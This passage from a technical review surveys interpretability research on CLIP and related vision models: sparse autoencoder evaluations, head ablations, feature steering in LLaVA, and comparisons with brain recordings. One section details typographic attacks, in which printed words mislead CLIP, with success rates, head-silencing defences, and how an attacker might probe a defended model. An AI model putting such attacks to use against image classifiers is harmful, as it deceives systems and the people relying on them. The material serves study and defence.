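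Another problem with the comparison between image models is that the researchers measured picture similarity with a different encoder for each model (SigLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer), and the typical similarity between unrelated pictures varies by encoder. The lack of correlation between the two scores is therefore weak evidence against using the monosemanticity score as Pach and colleagues did, to pick out the clearest features within one autoencoder, though it is good evidence that an average of such scores can't replace checking the labels.

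### Matching features to annotated concepts

Klotz and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from concepts that people had annotated and looking for features that matched them. They trained autoencoders on embeddings from CLIP's ViT-L/14 and from DINOv2, using bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes and MS-COCO pictures with 80 kinds of object. They counted each feature as either on or off, however strongly it activated.

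An autoencoder may split one concept among several features, so the method can combine up to three. Suppose only pictures 1 to 6 show a striped belly. Feature A is active on pictures 1 to 3, feature B on 4 and 5, and feature C on 1 to 12. A and C have the same F1 score, 0.67. The method uses a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision, so it starts with A, which is never active without a striped belly. It then adds B, the feature that best fits pictures 4 to 6. A picture now counts as a match if either feature is active, and F1 rises to 0.91. Adding C would lower it to 0.67, so the method stops.

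Taking the features with the best individual scores works much worse than the step-by-step method. With ten features allowed per concept for one type of autoencoder on MS-COCO, it scored 0.08 when there were 256 features to choose from and 0.16 when there were 2,048. The step-by-step method scored 0.34 and 0.40. Each figure is the F1 score minus that of an untrained autoencoder of the same size, because a longer list of features always contains more accidental matches.

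All the autoencoders scored well below classifiers trained directly on the embeddings, so the embeddings contain information about the concepts that no small group of features isolates. The score measures how well an autoencoder covers a list of concepts, but it doesn't measure how many features have a correct label, since most may match nothing on the list. Rare concepts scored poorly, and none of the four top pictures for "purple underparts" showed the attribute.

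The researchers then tested which measures can distinguish a trained autoencoder from an untrained one and from random activations. The average monosemanticity score hardly differed among the three. A measure of whether pictures keep the same neighbours after encoding was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for trained ones. The matching score and a causal test with edited pictures both clearly separated the trained autoencoders from the others on both datasets. But in the larger autoencoders, better matching sometimes went with a weaker response to the edits.

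### Partly random autoencoders

An untrained autoencoder is a weak baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used stronger ones, fixing one part of the autoencoder at random values and training the rest. They fixed either the vectors that the features add to the reconstruction or the encoder weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. In a milder version, training could change the feature vectors, but they had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

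Most of the experiments used language models. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the results for one type of autoencoder were:

| | Fully trained | Vectors kept near random | Vectors fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

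To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each feature and then predict from the description which texts would activate it. The model was right 90% of the time for fully trained autoencoders and 87% of the time for the best partly random ones, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that good results on such measures don't prove that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

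The summary figures understate the gap between the fully trained autoencoders and the random versions, because they use the best random version for each measure. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detecting concepts and 20 of 30 on editing, and they explained more variance in all 30.

The version with vectors near random also leaves training a lot of freedom. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting direction, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training could therefore move the vectors a long way towards real features. The versions with fully fixed parts are a fairer test of what chance can achieve, and they did clearly worse on two of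 the three measures in the table.

A test on artificial data supports the general warning. Korznikov and colleagues built vectors from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and used them to train four types of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 features. The autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. This fits the finding that rare features in SigLIP 2 differ from one training run to the next.

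For CLIP, the researchers only compared pictures by eye. They took rarely active features from autoencoders on four layers of a ViT-B/32 and from copies with random weights, and looked at pictures that activated the features at several levels. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer subject than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The matching scores of Klotz and colleagues are stronger evidence that training on CLIP's embeddings finds real concepts, but they compare trained autoencoders with fully untrained ones. Neither study measured how well a partly random autoencoder does on CLIP.

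Chiaburu and colleagues may have accidentally run something close to that experiment in their study of predicted activations. They report the largest cosine between any two feature vectors in each autoencoder. It is 0.3146 for the ReLU autoencoders on DINOv2 and 0.2111 for those on the other two image models, whichever of the three sets of photographs was used. Training on different data shouldn't give identical values, and random vectors would give roughly 0.29 and 0.21, so these feature vectors probably stayed close to their random starting values. The ReLU autoencoders' average predicted-activation scores were still 0.15 to 0.35, higher in every case than those of the TopK autoencoders, whose vectors did change.

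## Testing a label by changing the model or the image

If nearly every photograph of a sailing ship also shows the sea, the labels "ship" and "sea" will predict a neuron's activations about equally well, however many photographs one checks. Editing the sea out of the pictures makes the two labels predict different activations. Changing the model tests whether CLIP's output depends on a component in the way its label suggests. For example, the output of a head labelled "location" might vary with the place in a photograph without affecting how CLIP classifies a bird photographed there.

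Either kind of intervention needs a control. Suppose removing ten heads labelled "location" raises accuracy on pictures with misleading backgrounds from 50% to 70%. If removing ten randomly chosen heads raises it to 65%, most of the gain has little to do with the label. Researchers also have to check for unrelated damage. If the model can no longer recognise numbers, the ten heads did more than represent locations.

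### Removing the heads for backgrounds

The Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds from other pictures. A model that relies on the background will classify a landbird in front of a lake as a waterbird. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions TextSpan chose for each attention head and marked the heads that seemed to represent places or surroundings. They then replaced these heads' direct contributions to the embedding with averages. As a control, they did the same with ten random heads in five trials and reported the best result.

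| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best of five trials | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Labelled heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

Taking the best of five trials favours the control, but the labelled heads are still 15 points ahead in ViT-L/14. The lead is only 5 or 6 points in the other two models, and ViT-H/14 remains worse than guessing on its worst group.

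Worst-group accuracy can also rise for a less interesting reason. ViT-L/14 did worst on landbirds over water, so any change that made it answer "landbird" more often would help. The accuracy for each group shows whether this happened:

| Group | ViT-L/14 before | ViT-L/14 after | ViT-H/14 before | ViT-H/14 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 93.1% | 92.1% | 69.8% | 62.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 66.2% | 77.8% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
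| Landbirds on water | 47.7% | 72.9% | 71.0% | 87.9% |
| Landbirds on land | 94.8% | 94.9% | 96.4% | 98.0% |

In ViT-L/14, both groups with misleading backgrounds improved and the other two hardly changed. A general shift towards "landbird" couldn't produce this pattern, so it is good evidence that the heads carry information about the background. In ViT-H/14, waterbirds on water lost 7.5 points. Some loss is expected because the background had been helping there, but landbirds on land lost nothing, so this model probably also shifted towards "landbird".

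These side effects only concern birds. The same heads presumably help CLIP recognise beaches and city streets, and Waterbirds can't measure how much removing them harms that ability.

### Setting one feature by hand

Besides removing a component to test whether an effect depends on it, one can switch a component on and see whether the effect appears. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues did this with LLaVA, whose language model receives vectors for image patches from CLIP. They trained a sparse autoencoder on patch vectors from layer 22 of CLIP's encoder and placed it between the encoder and the language model. To steer LLaVA, they fixed one feature's activation at a chosen value for every patch, rebuilt the vectors and passed them to the language model. They did not change the weights of CLIP or the language model.

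Given a blank white image and asked for a short love poem, LLaVA wrote one that mentioned the colour white. As the researchers raised the activation of a feature for pencils, the poem first included attributes of pencils and then was only about pencils. Negative values suppressed a feature's object instead. When LLaVA was shown a cutting board with knives and strawberries, it first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still described the board and the strawberries. A laptop likewise became a computer monitor and then disappeared from the description, while a holder full of pencils remained.

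In a larger test, Pach and colleagues set one feature at a time to 100 and asked LLaVA to name in one word what an image shows. They then used CLIP to compare that word with the 16 pictures that most activate the feature. They tested 1,000 features on the white image and ten features on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Comparison | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Random photograph and class name | 0.185 |
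| White image, no steering | 0.212 |
| White image, steering | 0.259 |
| ImageNet photographs, no steering | 0.211 |
| ImageNet photographs, steering | 0.263 |
| Photograph and its correct class name | 0.283 |

Steering raises the score from about a quarter of the way between the lowest and highest rows to more than three quarters. The control is the unsteered answer. A stricter control would set some other feature to 100. The lowest row partly makes up for the weaker control, because the name of an arbitrary object scores only 0.185, so steering must do more than make LLaVA name some object.

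Both tests used features from the start of a Matryoshka autoencoder's list, where the broader features tend to be, so the averages may not hold for rare or specific ones. The evidence on side effects is also limited. The description still mentioned the strawberries, which is a good sign, but this evidence comes from a few selected examples. In the pencil example, strong steering stopped the model from writing the love poem the user had asked for.

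### Fine-tuning through sparse features

Further training on a particular task, called fine-tuning, usually makes CLIP better at that task and worse on unusual pictures. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, used sparse features to limit what fine-tuning can change. They trained an autoencoder on the embeddings of the original model, a ViT-B/16, and kept it fixed. During fine-tuning on ImageNet they minimised

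$$L_{task}+\lambda_1\lVert\Delta r-W_{dec}^{\top}\Delta s\rVert_2^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k\ \text{inactive before}}|s_k|$$

Here Δr is the change in a picture's embedding compared with the original model, Δs is the change in its feature activations, and p is the number of features. The second term penalizes any change that the features can't express. The third penalizes activating features that were inactive for this picture in the original model. The loss therefore favors strengthening or weakening the features a picture already has over adding new ones. For example, the original model classified a picture of a pirate ship as a schooner. The picture's strongest feature was for schooners, and its second strongest was for pirate ships. Fine-tuning reversed their order, and the model then classified the picture correctly.

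The next table includes, as a control, a simpler method that penalizes the squared length of Δr without using any features. "Unusual pictures" is the average over four variants of ImageNet, including drawings and deliberately difficult photographs.

| Model | ImageNet | Unusual pictures | Original features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 19% |
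| Penalty on any change | 82.8% | 64.5% | 67% |
| Penalty through features | 82.9% | 64.6% | 78% |

Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the simple penalty accounts for nearly all of the gain. Their method kept more of the original features, but it is trained to do something close to that, so this isn't independent evidence that the features matter. Its clearest advantage was on photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, where it scored 38.1 against 34.7 for the simple penalty, though the score varied by 1.6 between training runs. The two methods tied on satellite images.

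To check whether the changes had harmed performance on other images, the researchers tested the ImageNet models on four other datasets without further training. The new method did not reduce average accuracy, which was 87.8%, compared with 86.7% for the original CLIP and 83.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning in this way doesn't use the features' names, so at most it tests whether the learned directions are useful to preserve. Repeating it with an autoencoder whose feature vectors are random would test that more directly.

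### Misleading CLIP with written words

Another way to test a label is to leave the model alone and change the image. If a neuron responds both to an object and to its written name, writing that name on a picture of something else should push CLIP towards the wrong answer. Goh and colleagues called these typographic attacks in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. The team already knew that the model was using text to classify images when Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed them, so the attacks weren't a blind prediction from the neurons.

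The researchers first put wrong handwritten labels on household objects, which often changed the classification. To test this systematically, they printed a word at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and ran a linear classifier trained on the features of RN50-x4. When they printed "pizza" on a picture of a chihuahua, the probability of "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%, and the probability of "pizza" was 83.7%.

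They found some effective words by looking for neurons that respond to particular text, such as a neuron for piggy banks that also responds to "price", "cheap" and "$". They found others by trying short ImageNet class names one after another. They counted an attack as successful if the target became the most likely class, and excluded pictures that the model already put in that class. Without any added text, the model classified 74.2% of the pictures correctly.

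| Target class | Added text | How they found it | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | neuron | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | class name | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | neuron | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | neuron | 7.0% | 36.4% |

If the text caused errors only by hiding part of the picture, the wrong labels would vary, rather than being "waste container" for 95% of the pictures. The three attacks based on neurons are the most informative, because "trash", "meow" and "$$$" are not the names of the target classes. They show that CLIP's image features link the text with the object, as expected from the neurons' responses. These particular neurons may not cause the errors, since other neurons may respond to the same words. Removing each neuron and repeating its attack would test this.

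Goh and colleagues compared the attacks with the Stroop effect. People are slower and make more mistakes when they name the colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "green" printed in red. CLIP had a very high error rate when it classified such pictures by colour. Unlike a person, who can take longer over a hard case, CLIP does the same amount of computation for every picture.

The likely cause is the training data. Captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture, so reading those words helps CLIP match captions to pictures, and the loss doesn't distinguish a picture of a thing from a picture of its name. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) found in *SCAM* that both training data and model architecture affect how easily words in an image mislead a model.

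### Where CLIP reads

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the layers where written words enter CLIP's class token. They added a wrong class name at a random place in each picture and trained two linear classifiers on every layer of several OpenCLIP transformers, one to identify the object and the other to identify the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the final layer, the word classifier was more than 99% accurate.

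To find the heads responsible, they printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head, they measured what share of the class token's attention to patches went to the patches with text. This share was unusually high in a few heads, all in the second half of the network. One of these heads, in ViT-B, also attended more to patches in some ordinary ImageNet pictures, many of which had watermarks or copyright notices.

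The researchers then ranked the heads by this share and went down the list, zeroing each head's contribution to the class token. They kept a head switched off only if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had dropped by one percentage point or ten heads in a row had not helped. In the end, they switched off 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B and 29 of 288 in ViT-L.

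Blurring the text in the pictures gives a useful comparison, because it shows roughly how well the same model does when there is nothing to read. These are the results on 100 ImageNet classes:

| | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 74.4% | 79.8% | 83.7% | 83.2% |
| Misleading words | 46.9% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 46.7% |
| Misleading words, heads off | 66.8% | 72.2% | 75.3% | 68.8% |
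| Misleading words, blurred | 68.5% | 75.1% | 80.0% | 79.6% |

In ViT-B and ViT-L, switching off a few attention heads works almost as well as removing the text from the image. In ViT-G it falls 11 points short, which means much of the text's influence must pass through other parts of that model.

Hufe and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on pictures of this kind, so some improvement was guaranteed. Photographs of objects with handwritten notes are a fairer test, and accuracy rose on all three collections of these, by 9 to 31 points. On ordinary photographs of food and aircraft, the largest loss was 1.7 points. ViT-L's accuracy at picking the right word for a picture of text fell much more, from 65.8% to 35.5%. This loss makes the model unsuitable for reading signs or documents, but it is also what we would expect if the label "reading head" is correct.

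### Defences and current encoders

Some earlier defences left the heads alone. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) learned a projection of CLIP's embeddings that separates written from visual content, and a method called Defense-Prefix adds a trained token to the input of the text encoder. Liu and colleagues compared Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify with their own method, described earlier, choosing the heads to block either for their dissimilar pictures or for their reliance on words. The averages over five OpenCLIP transformers were:

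| Defence | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Heads with dissimilar pictures | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Heads that rely on words | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

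The last four columns show results on collections of pictures with misleading words. Disentangling and PAINT have fewer than 200 pictures each, so small differences there mean little. Liu and colleagues also tried blocking a head only when its output was unusually large compared with its output on pictures without text. This reduced the average loss on ordinary pictures from 1.0 to 0.2 points for the first way of selecting heads, but it protected less against misleading words.

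Encoders in wide use are still vulnerable without such a defence. Westerhoff and colleagues collected 1,162 photographs of real objects with misleading words and found that the attacks also work on large models that generate text, especially those with a vulnerable image encoder. Using a larger language model made the attacks less effective and improved reading of the words. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, reports an average accuracy loss of 26% across the 99 models in that benchmark. The five encoders in the table are older than SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2, so the table doesn't show how much the newest encoders have improved.

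Words added to an image can cause serious errors. Hufe and colleagues found that they lowered the accuracy of a CLIP model for skin lesions on one melanoma test from 84.1% to 62.1%, and that switching off some attention heads brought it back to 81.4%. But this defence protects only the class token. LLaVA and similar models use the patch vectors, which can still pass information about the words to the language model.

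It's also unclear how well these defences would work against an attacker who knows about them. Hufe and colleagues consider such a test infeasible because one can't use gradients to optimise written words. This isn't a convincing reason, since Goh and colleagues found some of their 2021 attacks, such as "shark" and "pizza", without gradients, by trying one class name after another. An attacker could likewise try different words, fonts and positions against a defended model.

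### What a successful intervention leaves open

Raising the pencil feature is enough to make LLaVA write about pencils, but the feature might also represent wooden objects or stationery. Removing heads leaves the same doubt about their labels. Backgrounds in Waterbirds differ in colour and texture as well as place, so removing heads for "blue and green surroundings" could produce the same improvement as removing heads for "location".

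To check what the reading heads respond to, Liu and colleagues ranked heads by how much they rely on patches with words, then repeated the ranking with scrambled letter shapes that don't spell anything. The two rankings were almost the same in ViT-B/16 (a correlation of 0.98) and similar in ViT-H/14 (0.79). The ranking from scrambled shapes also predicted slightly better how much silencing each head would help against misleading words. These heads therefore seem to respond to the look of writing, whether or not it is readable.

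In ViT-B/16, a ranking based on a plain border without writing predicted the effect of silencing a head about as well as one based on real words (0.55 against 0.57). Some of the model's "reading" heads may therefore attend to whatever is at the edge of the picture. In ViT-H/14, overlays without writing predicted the effect much less well than words did (at most 0.18 against 0.35), so the "reading" label fits that model's heads better.

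Whether a head reads words or only detects letter shapes hardly matters for a defence, because silencing it works just as well either way. The difference does matter for finding out what CLIP represents, and the most useful interventions for that are those where rival labels predict different results. Scrambling the letters distinguishes these two labels. For the location heads, one could recolour a lake and see whether their contributions still follow the place.

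## Using CLIP to study other networks and the brain

CLIP's Spider-Man neuron resembles certain cells in the human brain, now usually called concept cells, that respond to one person in many different forms. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy et al., 2005) describes recordings of these cells in eight patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. The electrodes reached the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

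Each patient first looked at about 94 pictures of people, buildings, animals and objects. If a picture excited a cell, the researchers showed three to eight pictures of the same subject in a later session. They recorded 993 units, where a unit is either one cell or a few that the electrode can't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these units responded to only 2.8% of the pictures on average. In 51 of the 132, the responses distinguished one subject's pictures from all the others better than they distinguished any of 99 random sets of pictures.

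One unit fired at all seven pictures showing the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and was nearly silent otherwise. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. Eight units responded to a subject and its name, but to no other name. Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same combination of photographs, drawings and writing.

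The likeness is weaker in other respects. One unit in a patient's brain responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. So the response seems to depend on what the patient believed the picture showed. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues argue that neurons in this region tend not to represent sensory features, which would suit a memory system. CLIP's neurons, by contrast, belong to a vision model, and some respond to a fragment of spelling such as "-ing".

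There is also much less evidence about what each cell responds to. A patient could look at about 90 pictures in half an hour, while Goh and colleagues checked millions of images to plot the activations of a single neuron. Quian Quiroga and colleagues doubted that each cell stands for one person. Some units responded to two people, and finding a cell's only subject among so few pictures would be very unlikely. If a cell responded to just one of 10,000 things a patient knows, a set of 94 pictures would include that thing less than 1% of the time.

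### Predicting brain responses from CLIP

Researchers can rarely record from single cells in people, so most comparisons with CLIP use functional MRI. It measures activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each containing many thousands of cells. An encoding model predicts a voxel's response from a network's features:

1. People look at pictures in the scanner, and the researchers average each voxel's responses to repeats of the same picture.
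2. CLIP's image encoder turns each picture into a feature vector x, either the final embedding or the activations of an earlier layer.
3. For each voxel, a regression finds the weights w and the constant b for which w·x + b comes closest to the measured responses. A penalty on large weights usually keeps it from fitting noise.
4. The researchers use the same weights to predict responses to pictures that played no part in the fitting.

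A common score is R², the share of the variance in the responses that the predictions explain. Suppose a voxel's responses to four new pictures are 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the model predicts 3, 2, 1 and 2. The squared errors add up to 2, and the squared distances of the responses from their mean add up to 6, so R² is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. A high score means that a weighted sum of CLIP's features predicts the voxel's response well, but the brain may compute that response in a completely different way.

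*Better models of human high-level visual cortex emerge from natural language supervision* (Wang, Kay and colleagues, 2023) used features from CLIP's ResNet-50 to predict brain responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans of people looking at photographs. The features explained up to 79% of the variance (R²) in the best-predicted voxels, substantially more than features from a ResNet trained on ImageNet's labels or from BERT, a language model. Part of the gain came from CLIP's better representation of scenes with people.

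The two networks in that comparison differ in several ways. OpenAI trained CLIP on about 300 times as many images as ImageNet has, and those images were more varied. CLIP also learned to match images with captions, while the other ResNet learned to classify images. Wang and colleagues therefore added comparisons that controlled for data and concluded that language had a larger effect than the size or diversity of the dataset.

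Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, describe one of those controls less favourably. That control compared a CLIP-style model with one trained on the same 15 million images without captions. They report that CLIP's advantage shrank and remained mainly in areas that respond to bodies and faces.

### Is language the cause?

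Two studies led by Colin Conwell dispute the role of language. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models*, found no evidence that aligning a vision model with language improves its predictions of brain activity when the architecture and the training data stay the same. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, then applied encoding models to an animal without language. Four people and six macaques looked at the same 1,000 photographs. The researchers compared vision models trained without text, ten models of CLIP's type, and sixteen language models that received only captions of the photographs. The average scores were:

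| Brain region | Vision only | CLIP type | Language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque, high-level visual cortex | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| Human, early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque, early visual cortex (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

Captions predict the responses of the macaques' high-level neurons about as well as those of the human voxels, even though macaques don't have language. This is probably because people write captions about the things high-level visual cortex responds to, such as animals, faces and food. Good predictions from language features are therefore poor evidence that language has shaped human vision.

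Conwell and colleagues also split the explainable variance in human high-level cortex among three predictors: the macaques' neurons, the best vision model and the best language model. The macaques' neurons shared 67% of it with at least one of the models. The vision model alone explained another 18.4%, and the language model alone explained the remaining 14.6%. If language were the main difference between the species, the language model should have explained more on its own than the vision model did.

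The CLIP-type group in this study wasn't matched to the vision-only group on training data. It included OpenAI's models, which were trained on 400 million image-text pairs. That should have been an advantage, so the tie is evidence against a large benefit from language. A small benefit could still be missed in an average over ten models and a whole region. The models trained with language did slightly better towards the front and sides of the visual cortex, particularly in an area that responds to bodies. The advantage for CLIP that remained in Wang's study was in much the same place. The two research teams disagree more about the cause than about the measurements, and both sets of measurements fit a small effect of language, limited mostly to areas concerned with people.

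Two networks can predict brain activity about equally well but work differently. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) found this in networks with the same architecture but different training, whose intermediate layers were arranged very differently. CLIP's layers followed the order of the brain's visual areas, unlike those of some supervised models.

### Evidence from stroke patients

Chen and colleagues tried to test the role of language directly by studying people with brain damage. They used representational similarity analysis, which needs no fitted weights. For each of the 4,465 possible pairs of 95 objects, they calculated how different the two objects were in the brain's activity and in the model's features, then correlated the two lists of differences. To isolate what CLIP adds, they removed what two other ResNet-50s could explain, one trained on labels and one (MoCo) on images alone.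 CLIP explained something extra in all four of their datasets.

They then scanned 33 stroke patients and measured the condition of the nerve fibres between the visual cortex and six language regions. In patients with more damage to the fibres leading to the left angular gyrus, CLIP's specific match with the visual cortex was weaker (r = 0.41 between match and fibre condition) and MoCo's was stronger (r = −0.51). The corresponding fibres on the right showed neither relation. This is the best evidence so far that CLIP's match with the brain is related to language, because an advantage from training data alone wouldn't depend on the condition of a patient's nerve fibres.

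This finding is still fragile. Only one of the six connections gave a significant result (P = 0.020), and Chen and colleagues didn't correct for having tested six. With the usual correction, P would need to be below about 0.008. The patients also looked at only 14 fruits and vegetables, which makes 91 pairs.

To control for training data, they compared CLIP with SimCLR, a method that learns from images alone, after training both on the same 15 million images. CLIP's extra match was no longer significant in two of the four datasets, and it no longer tended to be stronger on the left. The correlation with the left fibres remained at r = 0.34, compared with 0.18 on the right, but 33 patients are too few to show that the two correlations differ. Chen and colleagues point out that CLIP is much weaker when trained on so little data, so this control may underestimate the effect of language.

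Language has a clearer benefit for predicting how people feel about a picture. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* compares nine models from the SLIP family, in three sizes and with three training objectives (SimCLR, CLIP, or both together), all trained on the same images. The models trained with language predicted people's emotional ratings better than those trained on images alone. Such ratings may depend on what a picture means to people, and captions contain more information about that than pixels do.

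Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, trained networks to turn a picture into a language model's embedding of its caption. These networks matched the brain better than many leading models trained on far more data, so a good match doesn't require hundreds of millions of images. Because a caption describes a whole scene, with its objects and what they are doing, the benefit could come from learning about whole scenes rather than from language itself.

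### Captions for parts of the brain

Researchers can use this match to describe what a voxel responds to most strongly, whatever the reason for the match. If the encoding model uses CLIP's final embedding, the voxel's weights w form a vector in the joint space. Among embeddings x of length 1, w·x is highest when x points the same way as w. Researchers can relate this preferred direction to text, as they can for a neuron in CLIP.

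*BrainSCUBA* (Luo and Tarr, 2023) combined CLIP-type embeddings with a pretrained language model to write a caption for each voxel. Earlier studies mostly mapped the visual cortex with hand-picked pictures. A study that compares only faces, houses and tools can only find preferences among those three. Captions can suggest preferences that nobody had thought to test, and Luo and Tarr found finer distinctions within areas already known to respond to bodies.

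These captions can go wrong in the same ways as labels for neurons. In particular, a voxel pools the activity of so many cells that it may well respond to several unrelated things, which a fluent caption can hide.

### A language model that turns pictures into words

CLIP learned from images and text together. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann and colleagues examined a system that combines BEIT, an image encoder trained without text, with GPT-J, a language model trained without images. A single linear layer, trained on captioned pictures, converts BEIT's output for 196 image patches into vectors that GPT-J can take as input. The system can write captions even though GPT-J stayed fixed while the layer was trained.

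The translation into words must happen inside GPT-J rather than in the linear layer. If the linear layer did it, a patch showing a horse would arrive in GPT-J as something close to the word "horse". Schwettmann and colleagues tested this by finding the words nearest to the converted vectors and using CLIP to score how well they fit the picture. The average score was 19.17, compared with 19.22 for random vectors.

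To find the neurons involved, they took a word c from the caption and calculated for every neuron k

$$g_{k,c}=Z_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k}$$

Here Z_k is the neuron's output at the last image patch and y_c is the model's score for the word. If a neuron outputs 2 and each extra unit would raise the score by 0.3, g is 0.6, which is roughly how much the score would fall without the neuron. They then looked up which words the neuron's output weights promote. Unit 2019 in layer 14, for example, is active on horses and promotes words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". About half of the high-scoring neurons promoted mostly recognisable English words. CLIP scored these words nearly as high as the system's own captions (23.43 against 23.62), while words from other pictures' neurons scored 21.74.

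For the causal test, Schwettmann and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring neurons. Removing 6,400 of them, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the probability of the word by 80% on average. Removing as many random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Some drop was expected, since g estimates how removing a neuron affects that word. Still, the test confirms that the estimate holds when thousands of neurons are removed at once, and that the drop isn't due to general damage to the network.

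Like CLIP's multimodal neurons, a single unit in GPT-J connects a thing's appearance with its name. This required training only a linear layer between BEIT and GPT-J, so the two models must already have organised concepts such as horses and food in similar enough ways for a linear map to connect them.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports a similar agreement between separately trained vision and language models. For the same image, the models' embeddings agree better on captions that CLIP scores high than on captions it scores low. They also agree better on images that people prefer for a given caption, so the result doesn't depend only on CLIP's scores.

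### Features that CLIP shares with other vision models

If a feature also appears in models trained without captions, language is probably not the reason CLIP has it. Recognising the same feature in two networks is difficult because neuron numbers don't correspond between them. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) matches neurons by running the same images through both networks and comparing the neurons' activation maps. Two neurons count as a pair only if each is among the other's five closest matches. Without this condition, a neuron that is active almost everywhere could be paired with dozens of others.

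*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports matches of this kind between OpenCLIP's vision transformers and DiT image generators, in sizes up to about four billion parameters. Such neurons evidently don't require CLIP's contrastive loss. Words could still influence them, since image generators often learn with class names or captions.

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, compared 162 models, some trained on images alone. For each model, they calculated the similarity of every pair among 22,248 photographs of objects. They then approximated this table S with 50 non-negative dimensions:

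$$S\approx WW^{\top}$$

Each column of W is one dimension and lists how strongly each photograph belongs to it. Because all the models use the same photographs, one can compare columns directly. Suppose a dimension in one model has the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for a lion, a zebra and a mug, and a dimension in another has 0.7, 0.9 and 0. Their squared cosine is 0.96, so the two dimensions are almost certainly the same. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in all the other models, corrected for chance.

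The dimensions that recurred most were about kinds of things, such as animals or food. People judged 80% of them to have a meaning, sometimes combined with a visual property, and couldn't interpret 4%. They couldn't interpret 78% of the dimensions that recurred least. Mahner and colleagues then compared the nine SLIP models. The CLIP versions' dimensions were slightly less universal than the others', but the difference wasn't significant. With three models per objective, the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

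Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that the dimensions that different networks share best match the human brain. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain. This helps explain why studies of language and the brain keep finding small or conflicting differences. A network's similarity score depends mainly on features that CLIP shares with models trained without captions, so features peculiar to CLIP can change the score only a little.

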